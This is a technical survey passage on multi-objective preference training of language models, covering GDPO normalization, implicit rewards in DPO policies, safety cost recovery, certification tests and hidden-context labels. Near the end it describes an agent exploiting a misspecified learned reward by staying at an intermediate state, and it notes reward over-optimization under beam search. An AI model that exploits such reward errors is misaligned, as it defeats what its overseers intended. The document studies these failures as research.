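| Normalized reward 1 | +0.87 | +0.87 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| Normalized reward 2 | −0.50 | −0.50 | +1.50 | −0.50 |
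| Normalized reward 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | +1.50 |
| Sum | −0.13 | −0.13 | +0.13 | +0.13 |

GDPO now favours responses 3 and 4 because each earned a reward that no other response in the group earned. This preference comes from how often the group happened to earn each reward, not from a judgement that rewards 2 and 3 matter more. A developer may still welcome it, since rare successes are often worth learning from.

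### Results on tool use and mathematics

Liu, Dong and colleagues first trained models to call external software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct. The other was 1 for output in the required format and 0 otherwise. The policy generated four responses per question. The results are averages over five runs on a public benchmark of tool use.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
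|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | none | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | none | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO has a modest lead, which is smaller on the larger model. GRPO without the division still distinguishes totals of (0, 1) from (0, 2), but its models never learned the format, so preserving more distinctions is evidently not enough to make training work. The scale of the rewards may explain this. When all four responses are equally correct, GRPO's division magnifies the small difference in format. Without the division, the format reward remains small beside the correctness reward.

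In mathematics, the rewards were 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The policy generated 16 responses to each problem. Accuracy differed most on AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students.

| Model | Training | AIME accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | none | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% |
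| DeepSeek-R1 7B | none | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | none | 63.7% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | GRPO | 54.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | GDPO | 56.9% | 0.1% |

Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO broke the length limit less often than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. On the smallest model, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising. In a coding test with three rewards, GDPO had similar pass rates to GRPO and produced fewer bugs and overlong answers.

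*BalCapRL* applies the same idea to image captions, with rewards for accuracy, completeness and good writing. A 3-billion-parameter vision model scored 43.3 on a test of correct and complete description before training. Normalizing each reward before summing raised the score to 52.0, while summing the rewards before normalizing lowered it to 38.0.

In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of whether to normalize rewards before or after adding them. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics without using correct answers. One reward measured how many of the model's sampled answers agreed, and the other measured its confidence in each token. The two runs differed only in this order and used the same prompts, settings and random seeds. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy peaked at 73.0% with normalization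 first and 69.4% with addition first. By step 280, it was 67.2% and 46.5%, respectively.

Joarder and colleagues also found that when they added the rewards before normalizing, the gradient from the confidence reward was 10 to 20 times as large as that from the agreement reward, because the confidence scores varied more. Normalizing each reward first made the two gradients similar in size, so much of the gain may come from a better balance between the rewards. They did not test multiplying each raw reward by a suitable constant before adding, which could show how much of the gain depends on GDPO's separate normalization for every prompt.

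### Weights and conditional rewards

GDPO applies its weights to rewards on a common scale, but a recorded weight can accurately describe the update and still poorly predict the model's behaviour. Liu, Dong and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of overlong answers hardly changed at 0.75 and 0.5 with either method, and it clearly rose on AIME only at 0.25. Staying short is much easier than solving the problem, so the model learned it first at almost any weight.

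Making the easier reward conditional on the harder one, by giving the length reward only to correct answers, worked better. With this change, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the length reward's weight also had a more predictable effect.

A conditional reward merges objectives earlier, inside the score itself. A length reward of 0 can mean that the answer was too long, wrong or both. The recorded correctness reward still shows which answers were wrong, but the length information for those answers is lost unless the response itself was saved. A developer could likewise reward helpfulness only in safe answers. This would resemble SafeDPO's priority for safety, and the reward record would no longer show how helpful the unsafe answers were.

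### One scalar per response

GDPO normalizes each reward separately but, like GRPO, still gives the policy one scalar per response. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes this as a form of implicit reward weighting in which conflicting objectives can still interfere. For example, if a response has an advantage of +2 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, the sum at equal weights is +1, and training makes the unsafe response more likely. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training AI caregivers for extended conversations, also criticizes GDPO for allowing good performance on the other rewards to outweigh a safety violation.

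One response to this problem is to use the separate advantages before the sum erases them, as the multi-head critic in Pareto-Lenient Consensus does for individual tokens. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, do it for whole responses and without a critic. Their strict rule discards any response that has a positive advantage for one objective and a negative one for another. A milder rule computes

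| weighted sum of the advantages | / sum of their weighted absolute values

and discards the response if the ratio is below a threshold. Advantages of +1 and −1 give a ratio of 0, while +1 and −0.2 give 0.67. Prompts for which many responses have been discarded also get a smaller update. The method outperformed GRPO and GDPO on tool use and on a task that combined helpfulness with safety.

With the strict rule, the response with advantages of +2 and −1 no longer reinforces unsafe behaviour. But the rule also discards a response with +1 for helpfulness and −2 for safety, which GDPO would have given −1 and made less likely. The rule treats both cases alike because it filters on disagreement and gives safety no priority. It would therefore remove the kind of response that contributed most to SafeDPO's safety.

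## What the trained policy still reveals about its objectives

A developer who has lost the labels, scoring models and training logs may still have the policy. The policy and the reference policy together give a combined score for any finished response, as the derivation of DPO showed. They also give a combined score for unfinished responses, as a critic would. A model trained without a critic therefore still contains a value function, although only for the blend of objectives.

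### The value function in the log-ratios

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived this result by treating every token as a separate decision. When the whole reward comes at the end of the response, a shorter calculation is enough. Let R be the score used in training, such as r − λc, and let p be a prefix, meaning the first few tokens of a response. The probability of p is the total probability of all responses that start with it. Under the best policy, each of those has a probability of π_ref · exp(R/β)/Z(x), so

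π(p|x) = π_ref(p|x) · E_ref[ exp(R/β) | x, p ] / Z(x)

E_ref is the average over the ways in which the reference policy might finish the response. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

β log( π(p|x)/π_ref(p|x) ) = V*(x, p) − V*(x)

where V*(x, p) = β log E_ref[ exp(R/β) | x, p ] is the optimal soft value of the prefix, and V*(x) = β log Z(x) is the soft value of the prompt alone. The log-ratio of a prefix is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. If three tokens have log-ratios, multiplied by β, of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5, the soft value has risen by 0.7 since the prompt.

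A soft value gives extra weight to high-scoring endings because the best policy would produce them more often. If a prefix has two equally likely endings with scores of 2 and 0, and β is 0.5, the ordinary average is 1 but the soft value is 0.5 · log( (e⁴ + 1)/2 ) = 1.66. Yuan, Li and colleagues proved in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) that the soft value always lies between the average and the maximum. It approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks. Before DPO, *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) used the same kind of logarithmic average for sequence prediction models.

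Yuan and colleagues also showed that the identity holds for any policy and reference, however well trained, if R is the policy's own implicit reward. A policy trained by Safe RLHF, which has two separate critics, therefore also contains a merged value function. The scores for partial responses can only be as good as the implicit reward for finished ones, so the identity does not guarantee their quality.

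Even an exactly optimal policy does not reveal which tokens were rewarded. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues proved that two per-token rewards lead to the same policy and the same preferences if they differ only by Φ(next prefix) − Φ(current prefix), where Φ is any function of the text so far that is zero at the end. A token with a high log-ratio may have been rewarded itself, or it may have made a good ending more likely. The calculation above resolves this ambiguity by assuming that all of the reward comes at the end.

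### Do the partial scores work?

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and turned the entry-level job into a management position. The token-level scores singled out both errors and changed little elsewhere, although the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. This is only one example, with a single objective. With a blended objective, a low score would not show what was wrong with the token. In the Safe RLHF example, the dangerous ingredient and the irrelevant digression would get the same score at λ = 1.

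The theory also predicts that searching for a highly probable response under a DPO policy is equivalent to searching with a reward and a value function. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tried this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. Keeping five partial responses raised the win rate by 10–15% over ordinary generation, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 prompts. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, a typical sign of over-optimizing an imperfect reward.

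Yuan and colleagues ran a larger test in mathematics. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on correct and incorrect solutions to 33,000 problems, then used its log-ratios to score each step of new solutions. From 4, 16 or 64 candidates, they chose the solution whose lowest-scoring step had the highest score. The candidates came from three other language models, ranging from weak to strong.

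| How the solution was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No choice, one solution per problem | 39.1% |
| Probabilities of the Llama model before this training | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd, trained on labels for each step | 47.8% |
| Log-ratios after DPO | 50.4% |

The DPO scores beat Math-Shepherd, whose step labels come from finishing each partial solution many times. Adding such labels to the implicit model's training brought no further gain. These results agree with Nikulkov's tests on half-finished responses.

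In the second row, more than half of the improvement over a single solution was already available from the starting model, which had been through earlier preference training. Someone who has only the final policy and reads its probabilities as a score therefore cannot tell how much of that score came from the latest objectives. The log-ratio removes the starting model's contribution, but only with the right reference policy.

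When the DPO-trained model wrote the solutions itself, it answered 25.8% of the problems correctly, down from 45.2% before training. A policy's probabilities can therefore provide useful partial scores even when the policy writes poor responses.

### Expected values add, soft values do not

Leaving aside the KL terms, the expected values that Safe RLHF's critics estimate add up, as noted earlier:

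V(r − λc) = V(r) − λV(c)

A developer who knows the merged value, the reward value and λ can therefore work out the expected cost. The same calculation does not work for the soft values inside DPO policies.

Suppose a prefix has two equally likely endings under the reference policy. The first has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the second has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. Let β be 0.5 and λ be 1.

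| | First ending | Second ending | Expected value | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward (r) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.66 |
| Safety (−c) | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Combined (r − c) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The expected values for reward and safety sum to the combined expected value (1 + 0 = 1), but their soft values sum to 2.32 instead of 1. The expected cost is 0, but subtracting the combined soft value from the reward-only one gives an estimate of 0.66, and using the soft value for safety alone gives −0.66.

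The soft values disagree because each is based on a different expected ending, and the two endings cannot both happen. A policy trained only on reward would choose the first ending 98% of the time, and one trained only on safety would choose the second just as often, while the combined policy favours neither.

This limits what the saved checkpoints from SACPO or primal-dual DPO can show. For a finished response nothing remains to be written, so the helpfulness model and the final model give a correct cost lead after ideal training. For a prefix, the same calculation gives

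−β log E_reward[ exp(−λc/β) | x, p ]

plus a constant for each prompt, where E_reward averages over endings written by the helpfulness model. This is a soft cost, and it describes a model that developers may never deploy. Comparing two prefixes of the same prompt removes the constant but not the error. If every ending of a second prefix had a reward and cost of 0, the checkpoints would rate the first prefix as 0.66 more costly, even though the final policy's expected cost is 0 for both.

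The size of the error depends on β and on how much the endings differ in cost. In the example, subtraction gives a cost of 0.10 at β = 5 but 0.93 at β = 0.1, a typical value in the experiments described so far. If all the endings have the same cost, the error is zero. The checkpoints can therefore be accurate once a response has revealed the dangerous information, but they are less reliable earlier, when the response may or may not go on to reveal it.

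Sampling avoids the problem, as it does for a deleted Safe RLHF critic, and takes a similar amount of computation. Here the two checkpoints score the finished responses in place of the cost model. The average score is the expected cost, up to the same constant for each prompt, and is affected by any errors in the recovered costs. In the example, the costs of 1 and −1 average to 0.

### What the reference policy adds

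The log-ratio measures how training changed a preference, which can differ from the trained policy's final preference. Suppose response A's reward is 2 points higher than response B's and β is 0.5. Ideal training raises the log-odds of A over B by 4. If the log-odds were −5 under the reference policy, they end at −1, so the trained policy still gives A only 27% of the probability it assigns to the two responses. Someone without the reference policy might conclude that the training objective favoured B.

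Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, analyse such cases and conclude that DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives in them. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, however, both methods have their optimum at the same log-odds of −1. The example is better evidence that neither method guarantees a policy that favours the response people prefer. Yang and colleagues propose a constraint to correct this. Forcing the policy to favour A would require a log-ratio gap of more than 5, giving A an implicit reward lead of more than 2.5, and part of that lead would come from correcting the reference policy's bias.

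The derivations also assume that the policy can represent any set of probabilities. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example where it cannot, with three responses and a policy that has only one adjustable parameter. DPO finds the closest implicit reward that the policy can express, but which reward is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data. If one pair greatly outnumbers the others, training can reverse a preference and lower the expected reward. The implicit reward then reflects the number of comparisons as well as their results. A safety dataset with many examples of one kind of harm could distort the recovered costs of other kinds in the same way.

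### How well implicit rewards generalize

The original DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues left open how well a DPO policy generalizes to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward function. Later experiments partly answered this by training a DPO policy and an explicit reward model on the same preferences.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, each on one of three preference datasets. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out pairs, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in more than 90%, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

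The difference also affected further training. Lin and colleagues generated new responses with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, ranked them with either the explicit or the implicit reward model, and trained Gemma on the results with DPO. After two rounds, Gemma's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated why implicit reward models perform worse than explicit ones. An explicit reward model calculates its score from the hidden representation, a list of numbers that summarizes the text, while an implicit one uses the probabilities of the specific words. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probabilities of the alternatives, which often have similar meanings. A training step that favours a response can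 therefore reduce the implicit reward of its paraphrase.

Razin and colleagues tested this on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Four handwritten responses agreed, which counted as preferred, and four disagreed. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these perfectly. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models nearly reversed the intended preference on the new wordings.

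The difference was smaller on realistic data. The table gives average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
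| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on chat, however, implicit rewards were about 10 points better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work. Their results for familiar chat data also disagree with the near tie that Lin and colleagues found. The two groups used mostly different models and training settings, so the size of the gap probably depends on these choices.

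Razin and colleagues also tested whether an implicit model does worse because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. They trained models to recognize routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model classified 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit model, but never produced a correct route.

A more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), compares two 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models with the same base, an explicit reward model and a DPO model. Zhou and Li wrote four responses to each prompt in different styles, then rewrote the prompt so that only one style was suitable. The reward model picked the right response in 62.7% of pairs and the DPO model in 55.4%. When choosing among all four responses, they were right 39.3% and 31.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The safety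 category contains only harmless prompts that look dangerous and excludes refusals, so the benchmark measures sensitivity to style and provides little evidence about recognizing harm.

These findings also apply to the costs recovered from SACPO's checkpoints, because those costs are implicit rewards with the sign reversed. The costs may be accurate for responses like those in the safety data but wrong when the same dangerous instructions are worded differently. None of these experiments measured this, but one could test it directly by training an explicit cost model on the same labels and comparing its rankings with the checkpoints' on familiar responses, paraphrases and new topics. Until someone does, the explicit cost model is the safer record to keep.

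### Directions inside the network

A policy's hidden representations may contain information that its probabilities do not. The earlier proof that a MODPO policy is compatible with any safety score used only those probabilities, so it leaves open whether helpfulness and harm remain distinguishable inside the network.

Researchers can look for such information with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the hidden representation by a fixed weight and adds the results. The weights define a direction in representation space. The last layer of an explicit reward model works the same way, but training the reward model usually changes the rest of the network too. To study two objectives, a researcher would freeze the policy and train one probe on helpfulness labels and another on harm labels. The most useful test pairs would be like pair 1, where the more helpful response is also the more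 harmful one. On pairs where the more helpful response is less harmful, a researcher could mistake a single direction for general quality for two separate objectives.

A probe can succeed even if the policy never uses the information the probe detects. A stronger test would change the representation along the harm direction while the policy generates text. If the policy then refused more dangerous requests but answered harmless ones as well as before, the direction would have a separate effect on behaviour.

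Razin and colleagues' experiment with paraphrases shows how much we can miss by looking only at probabilities. They calculated the direction that best separated agreement from disagreement in the original responses. In models trained to follow instructions, this direction also ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, although the implicit rewards had ranked nearly all of them wrongly. In base models, which have had no preference training, it ranked about 97% of the pairs correctly.

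The result for base models shows that a network can learn the difference between agreement and disagreement from ordinary text, and it can presumably learn to recognize recipes for poison in the same way. Finding separate directions for helpfulness and harm in a DPO or PPO policy would therefore not show that preference training created them. To test that, a researcher would need to run the same probes on the reference policy and look for a change.

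Even a change would be only partial evidence about the labels. Suppose a developer trained one policy on separate helpfulness and harm labels and another on a single overall score with the same ideal result. If the probes found the same directions in both, those directions would reflect the content of the responses, not how the developer had organized the objectives. The results would also depend on how the probes' own training labels defined each objective. A helpfulness probe trained on PKU-SafeRLHF would partly measure safety, because annotators often marked a safe refusal as "more helpful".

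Probes or outside scoring models could still help estimate the trade-off. Suppose they correctly measure A's lead as 2 in reward and 1 in cost for pair 1, and as 0 in reward and −1 in cost for pair 2. The policy's implicit reward puts A ahead by 1 in both pairs. If a and b are the weights on reward and cost, then 2a − b = 1 and b = 1, so both weights are 1. With many pairs, a researcher could fit the weights and check how well they predict the policy's implicit reward. A close fit would show that the policy behaves as if training had exchanged one point of reward for one point of cost. Annotators who weighed both qualities in a single judgement could have produced the same policy, so a researcher could not tell from the fit whether anyone had collected separate labels.

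## Whether losing the separate records matters

A merged policy can be as helpful and as safe as one whose developer kept the two objectives apart, so ordinary evaluations don't reveal the loss of provenance. The loss becomes a problem when someone wants to change the trade-off, certify that the model is safe, explain one of its answers or remove a behaviour that no longer has a purpose. Each of these tasks needs some record of the objectives, but often one that takes fewer resources than a critic.

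### Changing the trade-off after training

Suppose a developer trained a policy at λ = 1 and a school now wants a version at λ = 3. If the developer kept only the combined labels, it has to collect new ones and train again, whereas with a reward model and a cost model it could change the balance without any training.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes LARA, a way to do this that leaves the language model frozen. The model first writes 20 answers to each of 2,000 calibration prompts, and the two scoring models rate them. A binary search then finds the λ that should bring the average cost to the limit, using essentially the same function as one-shot dualization. For each new prompt, the model writes 20 answers and the program returns the one with the highest r − λc. If the limit changes, the developer only has to repeat the search. The table gives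 results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost of the chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | limit out of reach |

All the rows use the same pair of scoring models, and the program meets every limit down to −4.50. But the whole range covers only about one point of cost. At λ = 17 the program nearly ignores helpfulness, and beyond that the frozen model doesn't write safe enough answers for the program to choose from.

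Safe RLHF still had the best trade-off in the paper's comparison. The scoring models rated LARA's answers more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless. GPT-4o-mini rated the two methods about equal, and its ratings of LARA hardly changed with λ. The paper attributes this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness scores correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible, but changing λ may also have made little difference that a reader would notice.

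LARA needs separate scores, but the model it steers can have been trained in any way. A developer can even apply the idea to a merged policy. Ideal training at λ = 1 multiplies the reference probabilities by exp((r − c)/β). Multiplying again by exp(−2c/β), which requires only the cost model, gives the policy for λ = 3, by the same factorization that SACPO uses. The drawback is that the model has to write 20 answers for every one that the user sees.

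### Certifying safety

A customer or regulator may want evidence that the finished model is safe, whatever its training aimed at. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test to Safe RLHF for this purpose. They set some prompts aside before training. The trained model answers them, a cost model scores the answers, and with a cost limit of zero the model passes only if

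average cost + t · s/√m ≤ 0

Here m is the number of answers, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t is a constant that depends on the accepted risk of error. For a risk of 10%, t is about 1.3. If the standard deviation is 10, the average cost has to be below about −1.3 with 100 answers, but only below −0.2 with 4,000. If a model fails the test, the algorithm does not release it and reports that it found no solution. To make failure less likely, training uses a stricter limit than the test does.

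The algorithm guarantees at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose true average cost is above the limit, provided that the average is approximately normally distributed and users' prompts resemble the test prompts. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it never returned an unsafe one. This reasonably supports the guarantee, since a method that failed 10% of the time would have only about a 4% chance of passing all 30 trials.

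Chittepu and colleagues trained their policies with RLOO, which has no critic. The test also doesn't depend on how the policy was produced, so a developer could run it on a DPO model with no training records. It does require a cost score separate from the reward.

That score is the certificate's weak point. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone and left out the terms that give Safe RLHF's costs a fixed zero. Adding 5 to every cost would leave their training loss unchanged, but many models that passed the test would then fail it. The certificate therefore applies to the average of a score whose zero may not separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Because it applies to an average, very safe answers can also offset dangerous ones, as in Safe RLHF.

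Human raters could avoid both problems. If they find no unsafe answer in a random sample of 300, the true share of unsafe answers is below 1% with 95% confidence. This test needs a definition of "unsafe" but nothing from the training run. But raters have to repeat the work for every new model.

### Explaining a choice

Separate value estimates have a longer history in reinforcement learning outside language models. Van Seijen and colleagues (2017) split the reward in the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* into parts and learned a value function for each, mainly to make learning easier. Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019) used such a split to explain their agent's preference for one action over another in terms of gains on some kinds of reward and losses on others.

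Safe RLHF's critics allow the same kind of breakdown during training, since their separate advantages distinguish the dangerous ingredient from the irrelevant digression in the earlier example. The game-playing agents, however, add up the separate values and take the action with the highest total, so the breakdown gives the actual basis of the choice. Safe RLHF's critics shape the policy's training but are not used when it answers a user. Their estimates can explain why an update favoured a token, but they are weaker evidence about why the finished policy writes it.

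For a finished answer, the reward and cost models give a similar breakdown without a critic. They can show, for example, that response A is 2 points more helpful than B and 1 point more harmful. Only a critic or repeated sampling can locate the harm within the answer, and a critic may do this badly, since Li and colleagues measured nearly flat critic predictions.

LARA provides some further evidence on critics. Besides choosing among finished answers, the researchers tested three methods that steer each token as the model writes. The strongest used value functions trained to predict the reward and cost of unfinished answers. It did better than applying an ordinary reward model to fragments, which agrees with Nikulkov's results. But the scoring models rated answers from all three methods as less helpful than the unsteered model's, and choosing among finished answers gave a better trade-off.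 The comparison somewhat favours choosing among finished answers, because that method generates 20 complete answers per prompt.

### Labels without a criterion

The methods so far assume that the data records whether each label was about helpfulness or harm. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when that record is missing. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influenced a label but is missing from the data, such as the annotator's criterion or identity.

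They prove that a score fitted to such data with the usual Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by Borda count, a voting-theory measure of the average probability that a response beats another. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally common. Annotators in this model always choose the response that is better by their own criterion, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.

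Suppose four answers to a dangerous question have the scores below. Half of the annotators judge helpfulness and half judge safety.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Average score | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on safety | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 3 | −9 | −3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 67% |
| General safety information | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Careless instructions | 1 | −10 | −4.5 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 17% |
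| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 50% |

By average score, the safety information ranks first and the refusal second. By learned score, the full instructions tie with the safety information and rank above the refusal. This is partly because the careless instructions are even more dangerous, so the full instructions win against them on safety. Without the careless instructions, the other three answers would all tie at 50%.

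Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average score from such comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them. If the annotators had recorded their criterion, the labels would still not contain the −9, because this model has no noise from which to infer sizes. But a developer could see from the labels that the full instructions come third of four on safety, and could then give safety priority.

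Siththaranjan and colleagues ran the experiment on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which half the labels are for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained scoring models on each half and on the mixture, with nothing in the input to indicate which criterion applied. They then tested each model on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the harmful answer got the higher score.

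| Scoring model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | mixed | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | mixed | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The mixed model prefers the harmful answer in a quarter of the pairs, although half of its training labels were about harmlessness. The last two rows show Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy. A distributional model predicts a range of scores for each answer, and the range is wide where the labels conflict. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% of this range penalizes answers that some annotators would strongly object to, which cuts the jailbreak rate by more than half.

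A developer can therefore reduce the damage without knowing which criterion was behind each label. The developer can also use the model to detect that something is missing. In another version of the model, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the mixture. A wide range of scores could equally come from annotators with different tastes, so it doesn't identify the cause. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that when the criterion is known, the ideal solution would be to combine separate models explicitly. The criterion is known for HH-RLHF, and keeping it takes one extra column in the data.

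### Means that outlive their purpose

The remaining argument for provenance is that behaviour can continue after the reason for it has gone. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an informal version in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. Someone who picks up the car keys to drive to the supermarket for chocolate puts them down on hearing that the shop has none left, because the keys were only a means. Storing the value of a means saves working it out each time, but the stored value can be wrong when circumstances change. Yudkowsky adds that people probably don't keep the full history of how they came to value things.

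Reinforcement learning has an exact counterpart. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, describe model-free learning as the gradual acquisition of cached estimates of long-run value. The usual mechanism is temporal-difference learning, which updates each estimate using the next one:

V(now) ← V(now) + α · [ reward + V(next) − V(now) ]

This formula leaves out discounting of later rewards. Using one estimate as the target for another is called bootstrapping. Suppose a lever opens a hatch, and behind the hatch is food worth 1. After long training, the lever and the hatch both have a value of 1. Then the food becomes worthless. With α = 0.1, the next attempt lowers the hatch's value to 0.9 but leaves the lever's at 1, because the lever's target is still the hatch's old value. After the second attempt, the lever's value is 0.99. Nothing in that number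 shows that it came from food, so nobody could tell from it alone that it is out of date.

*Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) shows how separate estimates avoid this. Its model of animal learning keeps one value function for each kind of reward and adds them up, weighted by current needs. If food stops mattering, the weight on food drops to zero and the food lever immediately loses its value. One motivation for the model was an experiment in which rats had learned that a lever delivered unpleasantly salty water. When researchers deprived the rats of salt for the first time, they went straight to that lever. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* discusses another experiment that seems to contradict this one.

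The reweighted total is correct only for the behaviour under which the animal or program learned the estimates. For example, a program that turns at random at a fork, with food worth 1 on the left and water worth 1 on the right, learns a value of 0.5 for each. If only food matters now, reweighting gives 0.5, but always turning left would earn 1. Likewise, after λ changes, separate critics for a language model estimate how well the old policy would do under the new weights.

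Evidence from animals and people also does not settle how often stale values drive behaviour. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites a series of studies in which, after moderate training, animals stopped working for a reward once it had been spoiled, but after extensive training they kept working for it. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites many other studies in which actions did not become habitual even after extensive training.

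### Does the argument apply to language models?

DPO does no bootstrapping. Its loss compares finished responses, so it has no chain of estimates in which one could become outdated before another. GRPO has no such chain either. A DPO policy's log-ratios imply values, but these follow from the policy's probabilities and are not training targets. On this narrow reading, the argument applies only to methods with critics.

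However, a similar confusion can enter through the labels. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers people who compare short stretches of behaviour and judge them partly by what they expect to happen next. The standard Bradley–Terry loss assumes that they judge only what has already happened. If every comparison is between two single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward equals the long-run value plus a constant. The learned reward therefore counts means as ends before any reinforcement learning starts.

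Their example shows how much damage a small error of this kind can do. An agent waits in a common state with a reward of 0, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal worth M, after which it returns to the common state. If M is 20 and the wait averages 100 steps, a full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward for the intermediate state is +1 instead of −1, staying there forever seems to earn 1 per step, compared with about 0.21 for completing the cycle. The agent therefore stays and receives a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

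Marklund and colleagues cite a real case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent with a learned reward stayed at the top rung. They leave a general theorem for future work. The severe outcome requires a means that the agent can return to or remain at, so it seems a greater risk for agents on long tasks than for a model that writes one answer.

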